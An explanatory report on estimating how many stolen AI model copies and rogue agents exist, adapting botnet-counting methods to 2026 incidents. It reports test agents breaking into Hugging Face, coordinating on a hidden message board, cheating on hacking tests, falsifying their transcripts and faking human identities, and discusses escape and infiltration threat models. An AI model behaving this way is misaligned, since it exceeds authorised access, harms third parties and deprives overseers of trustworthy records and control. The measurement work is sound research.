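# Estimating how many unsanctioned AI model copies and rogue AI agents exist

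## What is being counted and why it is hidden

Unsanctioned model copies and rogue AI agents are hidden populations because no register lists them and the people best placed to count them often have reasons to keep quiet. An unsanctioned copy is a copy of a trained AI model that somebody holds without the developer's permission. A rogue agent is AI software that takes actions its operator, the person or organisation running it, did not authorise. Estimating how many of either exist resembles older problems, such as sizing a criminal network of infected computers or counting unreported crimes, and the methods researchers developed for those problems may also work here.

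Unsanctioned copies and rogue agents overlap less than one might expect. A spy agency could run a stolen model for years with agents that follow every order. An agent can also go far outside its instructions while running on an authorized copy of the model on its developer's own servers. In the best-known incident of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents were rogue, but as far as anyone has disclosed, no copy of the model left OpenAI.

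### From a file to an agent

A trained model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in one or more files. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so the owner won't find anything missing.

A model's weights file does nothing until somebody loads it into the memory of suitable processors. Larger models need more processors. One trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, so holding them requires at least ten processors with 100 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes additional memory. Eight billion weights at the same precision take up eight gigabytes and fit on a good home computer. A deployment is a set of weights that is loaded and able to answer requests.

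A deployment by itself only answers requests. *Architect an open blueprint for cloud-native AI agents* (Nar, O'Malley and Zaalouk, 2026) describes the model as a stateless service, meaning that it keeps no memory between requests. Separate software, called the harness, makes it an agent. The harness sends the model a request, reads the answer, carries out any action the answer calls for (such as running a program or opening a web page), adds the result to a running record and sends the next request. This loop can continue for minutes or days. Each run, with its own task and history, is an agent instance.

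These parts need not share a machine. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first put each agent's running record, harness and sandbox (the closed-off environment where it runs code) in one container, and lost the record whenever the container failed. Its engineers then separated the three so that they could replace any one without disturbing the others. This separation makes agents harder to count from outside, because the machine that sends suspicious traffic may hold no weights, and a single agent instance may use several addresses over time.

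Some agents are even smaller. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source framework that calls on a language model for its reasoning. Such an agent can multiply by copying the text files. It doesn't need to exfiltrate weights, that is, transfer them out of the developer's systems without permission. The essay describes exfiltration as quite difficult for frontier models. However, the agent depends on a model that somebody else may be able to switch off.

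### Four units

"How many are there?" could refer to at least four things: files, deployments, agent instances, and the operators or groups behind them. A hypothetical example shows how much these counts can differ. Suppose a thief takes one copy of a model's weights, keeps it, and loads further copies at 20 sites. Each site runs 100 agents at once, since a modern server can advance all its active conversations a little at each step. Each agent works for exactly an hour, and then a new one replaces it.

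| Unit | At one moment | Over one day |
|---|---|---|
| Files held without permission | 21 | 21 |
| Deployments | 20 | 20 |
| Agent instances | 2,000 | 48,000 |
| Operators | 1 | 1 |

One theft could therefore be correctly reported as one, 20, 21, 2,000 or 48,000, depending on what is counted. The ratio of instances to files is plausible. According to *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a Cybernetic Forests essay on the Hugging Face attack, about 95% of the agents involved ran on a single internal OpenAI model. With about 700 attackers, that means more than 600 instances ran on one set of weights.

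The ratio can run the other way too. A hundred backup copies on a hundred disks make a hundred files and no deployments.

Published figures mix these units, and some use none of them. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, counts operators and agents separately, reporting one operator with 12 agents attacking organisations in 11 countries. The figure in the headline of Antipov (2026), *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* ("One order, 100 thousand actions"), is the number of actions taken by an agent that infected servers to mine cryptocurrency. The press also often counts "incidents", each of which can involve one agent or a thousand.

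Groups are also hard to count, because how a group is classified depends on whether its members coordinate. A fleet is many similar agents working separately, while a swarm is many agents that coordinate. The agents in the OpenAI test were meant to run separately, as a fleet, but investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them had set up communication with one another, forming one or more swarms. Even a single instance can be hard to count, because an agent can start a sub-agent and hand it part of the job. Whether to count that as one agent or two is a convention, and a count is of little use until whoever made it states which convention they used.

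### How many at once, how many ever, and how firmly

The two columns of numbers above correspond to a distinction from research on botnets, networks of infected computers that take commands from a criminal controller. Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University traced the large contradictions between published botnet sizes to the lack of an agreed meaning for "botnet size". They distinguished a botnet's footprint, all the machines infected at any point in its life, from its live population, the machines in the control channel at the same moment. The footprint measures how far an infection has spread, but only the live population shows how many machines could carry out an order now.

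Their data also showed a problem similar to that of counting agent instances. Controllers could order infected machines to create clones, which appeared as extra names in the control channel. Across 20 botnets with a combined footprint of about 130,000 bots, the researchers saw 2,383,500 clones, about 18 for every bot. An observer who counted each name as a separate computer would have overestimated the number of infected machines by more than a factor of ten.

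For agents, the gap between footprint and live population depends on how long a run lasts. If *L* agents are live at any time, each runs for a time *d*, and a new one replaces each that ends, then over a much longer period *T* the footprint is about *L* × *T* / *d*. Infected computers often stay infected for weeks, but an agent run may last an hour. A month's footprint can therefore exceed the live population several hundredfold even when that population isn't growing, so a rising cumulative total is weak evidence that agents are spreading.

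An estimate may also be a lower or an upper bound. A lower bound is a figure that the true total cannot fall below, such as a count of distinct, confirmed cases. An upper bound is a figure that the total cannot exceed, and it usually comes from the limited supply of something the population needs. If each deployment of a certain model needs ten processors, and no more than 1,000 suitable processors are unaccounted for, then at most 100 deployments can be running on them.

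An estimate is a claim about the probable total, and it always includes an assumption about the cases nobody saw. In the simplest version, if a method detects each member of the population with probability *p* and finds *n* of them, the estimated total is *n* / *p*. Finding 40 agents gives an estimate of 200 if the method catches one in five, or 2,000 if it catches one in fifty. The lower bound is 40 in both cases, and the rest of the estimate depends on the detection probability *p*, which is the hardest figure to obtain for hidden agents.

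Even the lower bound fails if one member appears on the list twice. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes an incident during testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, in which one agent created several fake human identities. A tally of suspicious accounts would have counted that agent several times. A lower bound also applies only to the unit and place counted, so finding 1,200 agents inside one company's tests doesn't establish a minimum number of stolen files.

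### Who holds the records

How well hidden an agent is depends mostly on whose machines it uses, because those machines produce the records.

Agents on the developer's own servers are the best documented. The developer runs the weights and the harness, and often the sandbox, so it can log every request, answer and action. A risk report from Anthropic describes automatic monitoring of the company's internal use of its coding agent, checks on proposed code changes, general security monitoring, and separate controls on the weights. With logs like these, a developer could in principle count the agents on its servers. Outsiders depend on the developer to check the logs and publish what it finds. METR's investigation concentrated on a single week of the Hugging Face affair. According to Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed*, METR's researchers had six days at OpenAI's headquarters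 to read the transcripts. Gizmodo adds that no legal mechanism forced AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, and it was two outside researchers who revealed that agents had used a German wiki as a message board.

When an agent uses a hosted model through an account, no single party has all the records. The company hosting the model has the requests, the answers and the account details. The operator has the harness and its files. The target of an attack sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them. The number of accounts is also a poor proxy for the number of agents, since one account can run hundreds of agents and one operator can hold several accounts. Agents that use stolen models are even harder to trace. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a cryptomining agent that looked for language models left exposed online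 by their owners and hijacked them. The host in such a case is another victim, who may keep few logs or none.

Anyone can download openly released weights and run agents on their own machines, or on machines they have taken over, so there is no outside host and only the operator need see the prompts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus from researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow. It uses the processors of the computers it infects to run the model that works out how to infect the next ones. Traces of such a virus would be scattered among victims who didn't know they had anything to report. It would increase the number of agents but not the number of unsanctioned copies, because the developer released the weights publicly. Furze, in *Rogue AI*, mentions a swarm of "open-source agents" that took 2,500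 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific, but "open-source" can describe the harness alone, and an open-source harness may well call a hosted model whose owner does keep logs.

Agents running on stolen weights are at least as hard to detect, and whoever holds the weights has an extra reason to hide them. The developer may have a record of the theft, such as an unusual transfer or an employee's access to a file, but it has no record of how the weights are used afterward. A logged transfer shows that one copy got out, but the developer can't tell from its logs how many more the thief made.

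The large agent counts of 2026 come from developers' own tests, where the logs are, so they don't establish that most rogue agents are in those tests.

### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and infiltration

Knowing where an agent runs does not tell us what it has done. Oliver Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (9 October 2026) distinguished four types because he thought people who said "rogue AI" were talking past one another. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, as human hackers have always done. Breaking out is getting past the limits of the environment meant to contain the agent. Sourbut wrote that both had already happened, and used the Hugging Face attack as his running example. The other two types, which he called "hypothetical but perhaps nearby", are full escape, where an AI system goes on operating beyond its developer's reach, and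 insider infiltration, where it works against an organisation from within.

The types matter for counting because they differ in whether the developer can shut the agent down. An agent that breaks in or out while running on its developer's servers stops when the developer ends the run, so it counts toward a footprint, and the live population may be zero by the time anyone hears of it. A full escape would create a standing population that nobody could simply switch off, which is probably what most people mean when they ask how many rogue AIs are "out there".

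On full escape, nothing made public by early December 2026 overturns Sourbut's judgement. In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) sorted the year's headlines at the end of November into an exploited containment failure (OpenAI and Hugging Face), a misconfigured evaluation (Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular), a weakness in how a coding tool handed trust to its host machine, and a controlled study with decoy systems. None of these is a model leaving with its weights. The cryptomining agent and the 12-agent operation came to light after Sourbut wrote, but human operators were directing both at other people's systems, so neither had escaped. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that models have copied their own weights and harness to another server in a controlled test, but they were instructed to do so.

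Insider infiltration is less clear-cut. Robert Wiblin describes a METR study with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, which concluded that models had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments" inside all four companies. That finding concerns what models could do. But METR's account of the Hugging Face attack also mentions, as outside its scope, a "subsequent compromise of OpenAI infrastructure", and agents that compromise their own developer's machines have come some way towards infiltration. Whether the episode qualifies depends on how long an agent must remain inside, and how much it must control, for a break-in to count as infiltration. "Hypothetical" seems slightly too weak a label for this type, although no one has shown a lasting case.

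### The dispute over "rogue"

Many commentators reject the word "rogue". Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, lists it with "escape" and "hallucinate" as terms that make faulty software sound like a person. He thinks this is convenient for the companies, because humans seem less responsible when the software seems more autonomous. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that in Anthropic's case the agents had done exactly what people told them to do. Glyn Moody, writing at Techdirt, also objects to humanising language, and Oli Buckley, a security expert interviewed in Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI*, rejects the label for the Hugging Face attack.

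Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, gives the most precise version of this objection. He writes that "rogue" "implies independently deciding to do something that was prohibited", and he finds no sign of a prohibition. OpenAI's agents resorted to hacking when they had difficulty collecting routine data, and the company could have forbidden hacking but apparently had not. On this view, calling the agents rogue excuses the company.

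The AI Security Institute said of its own incident that it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception show up so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting", which is hard to reconcile with the critics' claim that the software merely did as it was told. Häggström's *Going rogue* discusses the argument that OpenAI's models did not go rogue, and calls the Hugging Face attack the clearest warning shot so far. The critics do have a point about blame, because a company remains responsible for an agent it runs, whatever the headlines call it.

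For counting, the useful test is whether the operator authorised the action. The obvious alternative is to test for motive or interest. Trend Micro, a security company, has defined rogue AI as systems that act against the interests of their creators, their users or humanity in general. Applying that definition means deciding whose interests count and then working out what the agent was trying to achieve, which is difficult even with transcripts and impossible with only network traffic. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answer keys, but learned from the evidence that they had found a general method of cheating. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of attempts to mislead users. If "rogue" required a hidden goal, the count might therefore exclude hundreds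 of agents that broke into another company's systems.

Defining rogue agents by authorisation excludes the cryptomining agent that TechRadar's headline calls rogue, because that agent carried out a criminal's order. It belongs in a count of criminal tools. The definition also needs a rule for actions that the operator's instructions don't mention. Higgins treats whatever nobody forbade as allowed. This report instead treats an action as authorised only if the operator permitted it, expressly or by the plain sense of the task. An agent that breaks into a government database to finish a routine search therefore counts as rogue even if no instruction mentioned hacking. Under this rule, the count still depends heavily on what operators say they permitted. Axios, which Higgins quotes, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining "tens of thousands of incidents", and that some of the testing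 resembled exercises in which the companies try to make a model misbehave. An operator that later describes an episode as such an exercise removes its agents from the total, and outsiders cannot check that description unless somebody wrote the permissions down beforehand.

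## Counting infected computers at a point they all contact

A hidden population is easiest to count when all its members have to contact the same place. Most botnets have this weakness. An infected computer, or bot, is of little use to its controller until it receives orders, so it contacts a server whose location the malware stores or can compute. If defenders take over that location, they receive the bots' messages and can log each one. A server that receives this diverted traffic is called a sinkhole.

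### A sinkhole, step by step

*Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes how a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over Torpig, a botnet that stole bank passwords. Torpig's bots found their controller by computing a domain name from the current date, which gave them all the same name each week, and trying it with .com, .net and .biz in turn. The botnet's operators registered few of these names in advance. The researchers worked out the formula and bought the .com and .net names for three weeks, starting on 25 January 2009.

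The researchers' server sent each bot a valid acknowledgement, so the bots contacted it again every 20 minutes instead of moving on to the .biz names, which the criminals already owned. After ten days the controllers sent out a new version of the malware with a different formula, and the researchers lost control.

Each call carried an identifier that the malware had computed from the hard disk, usually from its model and serial number. The researchers logged 180,835 distinct identifiers. They then checked whether two machines could share one, and found 2,079 cases in which the same identifier arrived with conflicting details, such as a different operating system. Counting each distinct combination of identifier and details gave 182,914 machines. The researchers then removed those that weren't victims. Forty had the identifiers that standard virtual machines produce, which probably meant that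 other researchers were studying the malware, and 74 had sent requests that no real bot would send. That left 182,800.

This is about as good as a count of a hidden population can be. Any bot that was switched on and online during the ten days had to make contact, so the probability of detecting it was close to one. That contact also identified the computer as infected, because ordinary software had almost no reason to contact a domain name that only Torpig's formula produced. The count missed computers that stayed off for the whole period.

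### Crawlers and sensors

Some controllers have stopped using a central server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a list of other bots, its peers, and exchanges orders with them, so defenders have no single domain name to take over. In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues compared two ways of counting such botnets in November 2012.

A crawler starts from a few known bots, requests each one's peer list, and repeats this with every machine listed until it finds no new ones. It can query only machines that accept incoming connections, which computers behind a home router or a company firewall usually don't. Most of the botnets in the study left such computers off their peer lists. Where the lists did include them, the crawler could not check that the entries were real. Crawling is also slow. Bots in the Sality botnet returned one list entry per request, and those in the Zeus botnet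 blocked any machine that sent requests too often, so the network had changed by the time a crawl ended.

A sensor waits for bots to contact it, whereas a crawler contacts them. Researchers set one up by getting a fake peer onto the bots' lists. The sensor can detect computers behind routers, which a crawler cannot reach, because those computers can make outgoing connections even though they cannot receive incoming ones. It misses any bot that doesn't have its address. Rossow and colleagues therefore set up their sensors three weeks early and started counting once the daily number of bots contacting them had levelled off.

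| Botnet, over 24 hours | Crawler found | Answered the crawler | Called the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 (one of four networks) | 346,069 | 92,531 | 438,511 |

The Sality crawler found about one in 41 of the addresses that the sensor logged. The gap was much smaller for ZeroAccess, whose bots shared the addresses of every kind of peer. The sensors also missed some bots, since between 1.5% and 13% of the bots that answered a crawler never contacted the sensor in the same botnet.

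Rossow and colleagues considered the combined results reasonable lower bounds on the botnets' sizes. But the table counts internet addresses, and one machine can use several in a day. Zeus bots had lasting identifiers, and the number of identifiers at the sensor levelled off at about 140,000 while the number of addresses passed 190,000. An address count is a lower bound on machines only if it misses more machines than it double-counts.

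### Why an address is not a machine

Internet providers often change their customers' addresses, in some cases every day, which makes one machine look like several. Machines in a household or office that connect through one router share a single public address, so they look like one machine.

The inflation rate is the number of addresses divided by the number of machines, *R* = *A* / *M*. Suppose each machine uses an average of *a* addresses during the observation period, and each address is used by an average of *s* infected machines. The number of distinct machine-address pairs equals both *M* × *a* and *A* × *s*, so *R* = *a* / *s*. A rate of one can mean that addresses never change and infected machines never share them, or that large errors from changing addresses and shared addresses cancel out.

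In Torpig's case, 1,247,642 addresses contacted the server, so *R* was 6.83. One machine used 694 addresses in the ten days. Bots also commonly shared addresses. Stone-Gross and colleagues found one set of 9,336 bots that had only 2,753 addresses among them. The rate also varied widely by country.

| Country | Addresses | Machines | Inflation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.90 |
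| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.24 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.35 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.75 |
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.83 |

Going by addresses, Germany had twice as many infections as the United States. It actually had fewer than half as many.

The length of the observation matters as much as the place. Over a single hour, the numbers of addresses and machines differed by 1.3%, because bots made contact every 20 minutes and few addresses changed in between. Over a day, the difference was 36.5%. New addresses appeared at an average of 4,690 an hour throughout the observation, whereas more than three quarters of the machines had appeared within the first 48 hours. A running total of addresses will therefore keep rising even if a botnet has stopped growing. An hourly count estimates the live population well. For Torpig, this averaged about 48,500. However,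 an hourly count omits machines that are off at the time.

Identifiers can also mislead if they are easy to create. *One Botnet to Rule Them All* (Monrose, 2007), part of the Johns Hopkins study by Abu Rajab and colleagues, reported 1,153,371 bots by user ID but only 426,279 by address. For Torpig, the count by identifier was the smaller one. Torpig's identifiers came from a hard disk, whereas these were nicknames in a chat channel, and a bot could easily take a new nickname or add clones. Neither total allows for machines that belonged to more than one botnet.

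About half of the botnets in that study published no list of members, so the researchers looked for an indirect contact point. Before a bot can contact its controller, it must use a name server to translate the controller's name into an address, and the name server stores that address for a while. The researchers queried 800,000 name servers and found traces of at least one botnet on 11% of them. Monrose warned against concluding that 11% of computers were infected. A trace shows that at least one of the server's users was infected, and a name server can have a few users or very many.

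### The dispute over Mariposa

Researchers understood all this by 2009, but the following year a count of addresses was still taken for a count of computers. A working group of security companies had redirected the Mariposa botnet to a sinkhole. Panda Security's *Mariposa stats* lists 2,717,812 addresses in India, or 19.16% of the total, which implies about 14.2 million addresses worldwide. Panda warns on the same page that the number of addresses can be higher or lower than the number of computers.

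The warning got lost in news coverage. iTnews' *Analysts pick apart "huge" Mariposa botnet* attributed a figure of 13 million infected PCs to Panda. InternetNews' *Mariposa Hackers Busted in Giant Botnet Scam* gave 12.7 million addresses in one paragraph and more than 13 million PCs in the next. When police arrested the malware's alleged author that July, *Authorities ID Mariposa Botnet Creator* (Prince, 2010) still put the botnet at between 8 and 12 million computers.

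In *NSP-SEC*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Lanstein (2010) objected that the 13 million were addresses seen over more than a month. Lanstein, who worked at the security company FireEye, had consistently found about ten addresses per bot over a week in three other large botnets. The Mariposa count ran for longer, so he estimated the true size at "well under 1M", an estimate he called an "unscientific finger-in-the-wind".

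He was right that the sinkhole data didn't support 13 million computers, but his own figure is also uncertain. Dividing 13 million by Torpig's inflation rate for Germany gives just under a million machines, while the American rate gives 4.5 million. Mariposa was observed for longer than Torpig, which would push both results down. But about 40% of Mariposa's addresses were in India, Mexico and Brazil, and the Torpig study's published rates, which cover its ten worst-hit countries, include none of the three. The number of machines in Mariposa remains uncertain, probably by a factor of several.

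According to eWeek, Giles Hogben, who edited a report on botnets, complained that published estimates of botnet size often came with no explanation of the method. He added that larger threats tended to attract more funding, which gave organisations a reason to publicise inflated figures.

### Correcting for changing addresses

If the inflation rate depends on how long each provider lets a customer keep an address, measuring those times should let researchers correct the count. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method based on this idea, called CARDCount.

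Take a provider that gives every customer a new address each *d* days, and suppose that researchers watch for *T* days. An address will appear in their log if the machine received it at any time from *d* days before the watch began until the watch ended, a span of *d* + *T* days. The machine receives one new address every *d* days, so on average it will show (*d* + *T*) / *d* addresses. With daily changes and a week of watching that makes eight, one more than the number of days, because the watch usually begins and ends partway through an address's life. The estimated number of machines is therefore

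*M* = *A* × *d* / (*d* + *T*).

If researchers see 8,000 addresses in a week, the estimate is 1,000 machines for a provider that changes addresses daily and about 6,500 for one that changes them every 30 days. Real providers are less regular. Deutsche Telekom changed two thirds of its addresses after 24 hours, but Bell Canada had no clear schedule. CARDCount therefore averages *d* / (*d* + *T*) over a sample of measured durations for each network, multiplies the average by the number of addresses seen there, and adds the networks' estimates together.

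The durations came from RIPE Atlas, a project with more than 10,000 small measuring devices in volunteers' homes and offices. Each device has a permanent identifier and regularly reports its current address. The devices also served as a test population because their true number was known. The table gives each method's estimate divided by that number, so 1.00 is an exact match.

| Method | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days |
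|---|---|---|---|
| Counting addresses | 1.14 | 2.06 | 5.12 |
| Peak number active at once, summed over networks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| CARDCount | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Taking the peak number of devices active at once worked best here, but only because the devices are nearly always on. When the researchers simulated seeing each device in only 30% of hours, the one-day result fell to 0.42 for the peak method but only to 0.95 for CARDCount, because CARDCount requires only one sighting of an address.

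CARDCount also produces a 95% confidence interval, which the researchers believe no earlier method of this kind had done. The interval reflects how much the address durations vary within each network and how many addresses the researchers saw there. It doesn't account for other sources of error, and in the simulations with 50% and 80% hourly coverage, the true number fell outside it.

The test favoured the method because the durations came from the same devices it then had to count. Böck and colleagues partly addressed this by deliberately altering the durations, and found that errors of two hours made little difference. Real botnets are harder to measure. Over 28 days, CARDCount reduced 33,496 addresses in the Hajime botnet to 7,269 machines, and 37,389 in the Mirai botnet to 8,654. Those addresses were only a few percent of each botnet's total, because few of the affected networks had the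 20 measuring devices the method required. The paper describes CARDCount as 51.6% and 69.1% more accurate than the peak method on these two botnets, but nobody knew their true sizes. The percentages are the gaps between the two methods' results, and they treat CARDCount's result as correct.

Another limit would matter for short-lived agents. When bots turn over rapidly, CARDCount's estimate is closer to the average live population than to the footprint. For example, if seven bots each live for one day of a week, one after another, at a provider that changes addresses daily, CARDCount will report roughly one machine, because the log looks like that of a single machine changing its address.

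### Kimwolf and the bots a sinkhole cannot see

The same problems affect current counts. Kimwolf is a botnet of Android TV boxes that the Chinese security group XLab discovered in October 2025. XLab took over one of its several controller names. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports about 1.36 million addresses on 3 December, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December, with 2.7 million distinct addresses over the three days.

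XLab estimated "conservatively" that more than 1.8 million devices were infected, rather than treating the 2.7 million as a count of devices. It reasoned that it controlled only some of the servers, that different versions of the malware contacted different servers, and that boxes in different time zones were rarely all on at once. The peak on 4 December came when somebody else shut down other Kimwolf servers and their bots switched to XLab's.

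This reasoning is sensible, but 1.8 million isn't a strict lower bound. If Kimwolf's addresses changed at Torpig's daily rate, 1.83 million addresses would correspond to about 1.34 million devices, and the botnet would reach 1.8 million only if it included enough bots that XLab never saw. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about bots that XLab didn't observe. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) put the number at more than 2 million boxes in January.

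A fall in the detection probability can look like a fall in the number of infected machines. Kimwolf's operators later replaced their servers, and XLab's daily count dropped to about 200,000. Someone who had only the daily counts might have concluded that the botnet had lost almost nine tenths of its machines in days, when many had started contacting different servers.

Even a good count depends on which devices are considered part of the botnet. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) covers XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes that Google and its partners dismantled in November. Experts involved said the action would probably also cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other compromised systems. XCPE made money by renting out its victims' internet connections through "residential proxy" services, which let customers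 make their traffic appear to come from a home. A customer who rents a thousand of these connections can deliberately inflate a count by making one machine look like a thousand.

### A model host's logs

Agents that use a hosted model have a contact point much like Torpig's, because they call the company hosting the model at every step. The company sees far more than a sinkhole operator does, and it doesn't need to take over anything to do so.

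A call to Torpig's server was itself evidence of infection, but a model host receives mostly legitimate traffic, and a rogue agent's requests can look like anyone else's. The host therefore has to identify the rogue agents, and even if its log is complete, its count can be no more accurate than the check it uses. If one agent run in 100,000 is rogue, and an automatic check catches every rogue run but wrongly flags one legitimate run in 1,000, the flagged runs will include about 100 legitimate ones for each rogue one.

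Accounts, like internet addresses, can greatly outnumber the actors behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic attributed the accounts to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, an average of about 8,000 accounts each. Counting accounts would therefore overstate the number of organisations responsible by a far larger factor than any in the Torpig data.

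Anthropic linked the accounts through their internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. The accounts it traced to DeepSeek had payment methods in common and sent synchronised requests. None of the three companies had publicly responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, so the attribution depends on evidence that Anthropic holds and has only summarised.

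These figures don't measure unsanctioned copies or rogue agents. Distillation produces new weights that imitate the original model, while the developer's weights stay on its servers. People or ordinary programs, rather than agents, could have sent the 16 million messages. But someone running many agents against a host's wishes could use the same arrangements, so the case shows the difficulties that counting accounts would face.

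According to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that it banned. Replacements inflate a count of accounts just as address changes inflate a count of addresses, and CARDCount's formula applies with the average life of an account as *d*. If fraudulent accounts lasted ten days on average and the host watched for 90, a total of 24,000 accounts would correspond to about 2,400 open at any time. If the host became stricter and accounts lasted only five days, keeping 2,400 open would take 45,600 accounts over the same period. A rising number of banned accounts may therefore mean only that the host is banning them faster. A host can make this correction more easily than botnet researchers can, since it knows when each account opened and closed. It would still need other evidence to group the open accounts by owner, because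 one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

An account, like an office's shared address, can also represent several parties. That reseller, for example, mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

A host may be able to count agents more accurately from the text of their requests than from their accounts. The harness usually has to resend the agent's running record at each step, so successive requests from one agent instance begin with the same long passage. A host could use that passage to link the requests and count runs directly, even across different accounts or addresses. The links would break whenever the harness shortened the record or started a sub-agent with a fresh one, and the count would then be too high. But the record is harder to change than a name the agent chooses for itself, because the agent needs the record for its work.

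No single host sees every agent, because an operator can spread requests over several companies' models. The resellers in Anthropic's report also went through other companies' cloud platforms. So each host is in XLab's position and clearly sees only the agents that call it. Adding the hosts' totals would count an agent twice if it used models from two hosts, unless the hosts compared records.

Agents that run on their operator's own copy of a model, whether stolen or openly released, don't appear in any host's logs. Crawlers and sensors can't count these agents unless the agents contact one another, which agents in a fleet don't need to do.

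## Counts of known agent swarms from company records and public traces

The fullest count of rogue agents so far comes from a developer's own records. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could count them because it had a transcript of nearly every agent involved. In late August, outside researchers found thousands of messages that other OpenAI agents had left on a German wiki, but the researchers had no transcripts, so they could count only the messages.

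### The count inside OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found in six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details from their report.

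On 7 July, OpenAI began launching agents to attempt ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program using a particular flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but by the next day some were leaving messages for one another in a shared storage area on an OpenAI server.

| What the investigators counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents launched | tens of thousands |
| Entries in the storage area | about 20 million |
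| Entries that agents wrote for one another | about 1.2 million |
| Messages and files, after joining the fragments | over 70,000 |
| Agents on the message board | about 1,200 |
| Agents in the attack on Hugging Face | about 700 |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments, because agents had to split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of pieces. More than a million entries came from just 5,855 files. Counting each entry as a message would have overestimated the number of messages by a factor of about 17. Even the corrected total depended on the method. An AI model that picked out important messages from the transcripts instead listed about 110,000, which the investigators think is too high, probably because it includes messages that agents tried to post and couldn't.

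The number of agents comes from the transcripts, each of which records one agent run. OpenAI searched two models' ExploitGym transcripts for the board's location and found 1,196 matching transcripts, presumably the source of the figure of about 1,200. Of these, 1,074 were from an unreleased research model and 122 were from the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. A run could match by reading the board without posting. An earlier batch, which partly overlapped this one, brought the team's total to about 1,300 transcripts.

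The figure of 700 attackers is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and flagged any agent that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped the attack, such as by looking online for exposed passwords, so the total includes agents that may never have touched Hugging Face's servers. The investigators could check only a small part of this work by hand. They also report that a similar automated search for agents that had falsified parts of their own transcripts missed cases they already knew about.

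Both totals are based on traces the agents left, so they don't measure how many were running at once. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. The number still running had therefore already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

The share of agents that joined in is also unclear, because OpenAI withheld the exact number it launched. If it launched 20,000, about 6% used the board, and if it launched 90,000, little more than 1% did. The 1,200 also exclude agents that broke the rules without finding the board. The storage area held about 18.8 million entries that weren't messages, and a sample suggested that over 90% of them came from agents cheating on hacking tests. The 1,200 may have produced most of these entries, but any agents that cheated without using the board would also have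 been acting without authorisation, and nobody has published a count of them.

### Matching messages to agents

The agents signed their messages with names they had chosen, and at first the investigators didn't know whether each name belonged to a single agent. Once they had the larger set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the run that produced it, and they found that a name usually referred to one agent throughout.

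The name on a message did not always show which agent had written it. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted as another. Agents then began using digital signatures to prove who had written a message, and by the end of that day there were 429 signed messages under 19 names. An agent could also lose its recent memory when the machine it ran on reset. One agent found messages of its own that it had no record of sending, and an observer who could see only the board might have taken it for two agents.

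To check whether they were missing any transcripts, Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the step that produced each one. The agent found the exact step for 93 messages and the likely author, but not the step, for another six. It could not match the remaining message to any author. The researchers concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. They estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of the activity, because resets and early cut-offs had removed parts of many runs.

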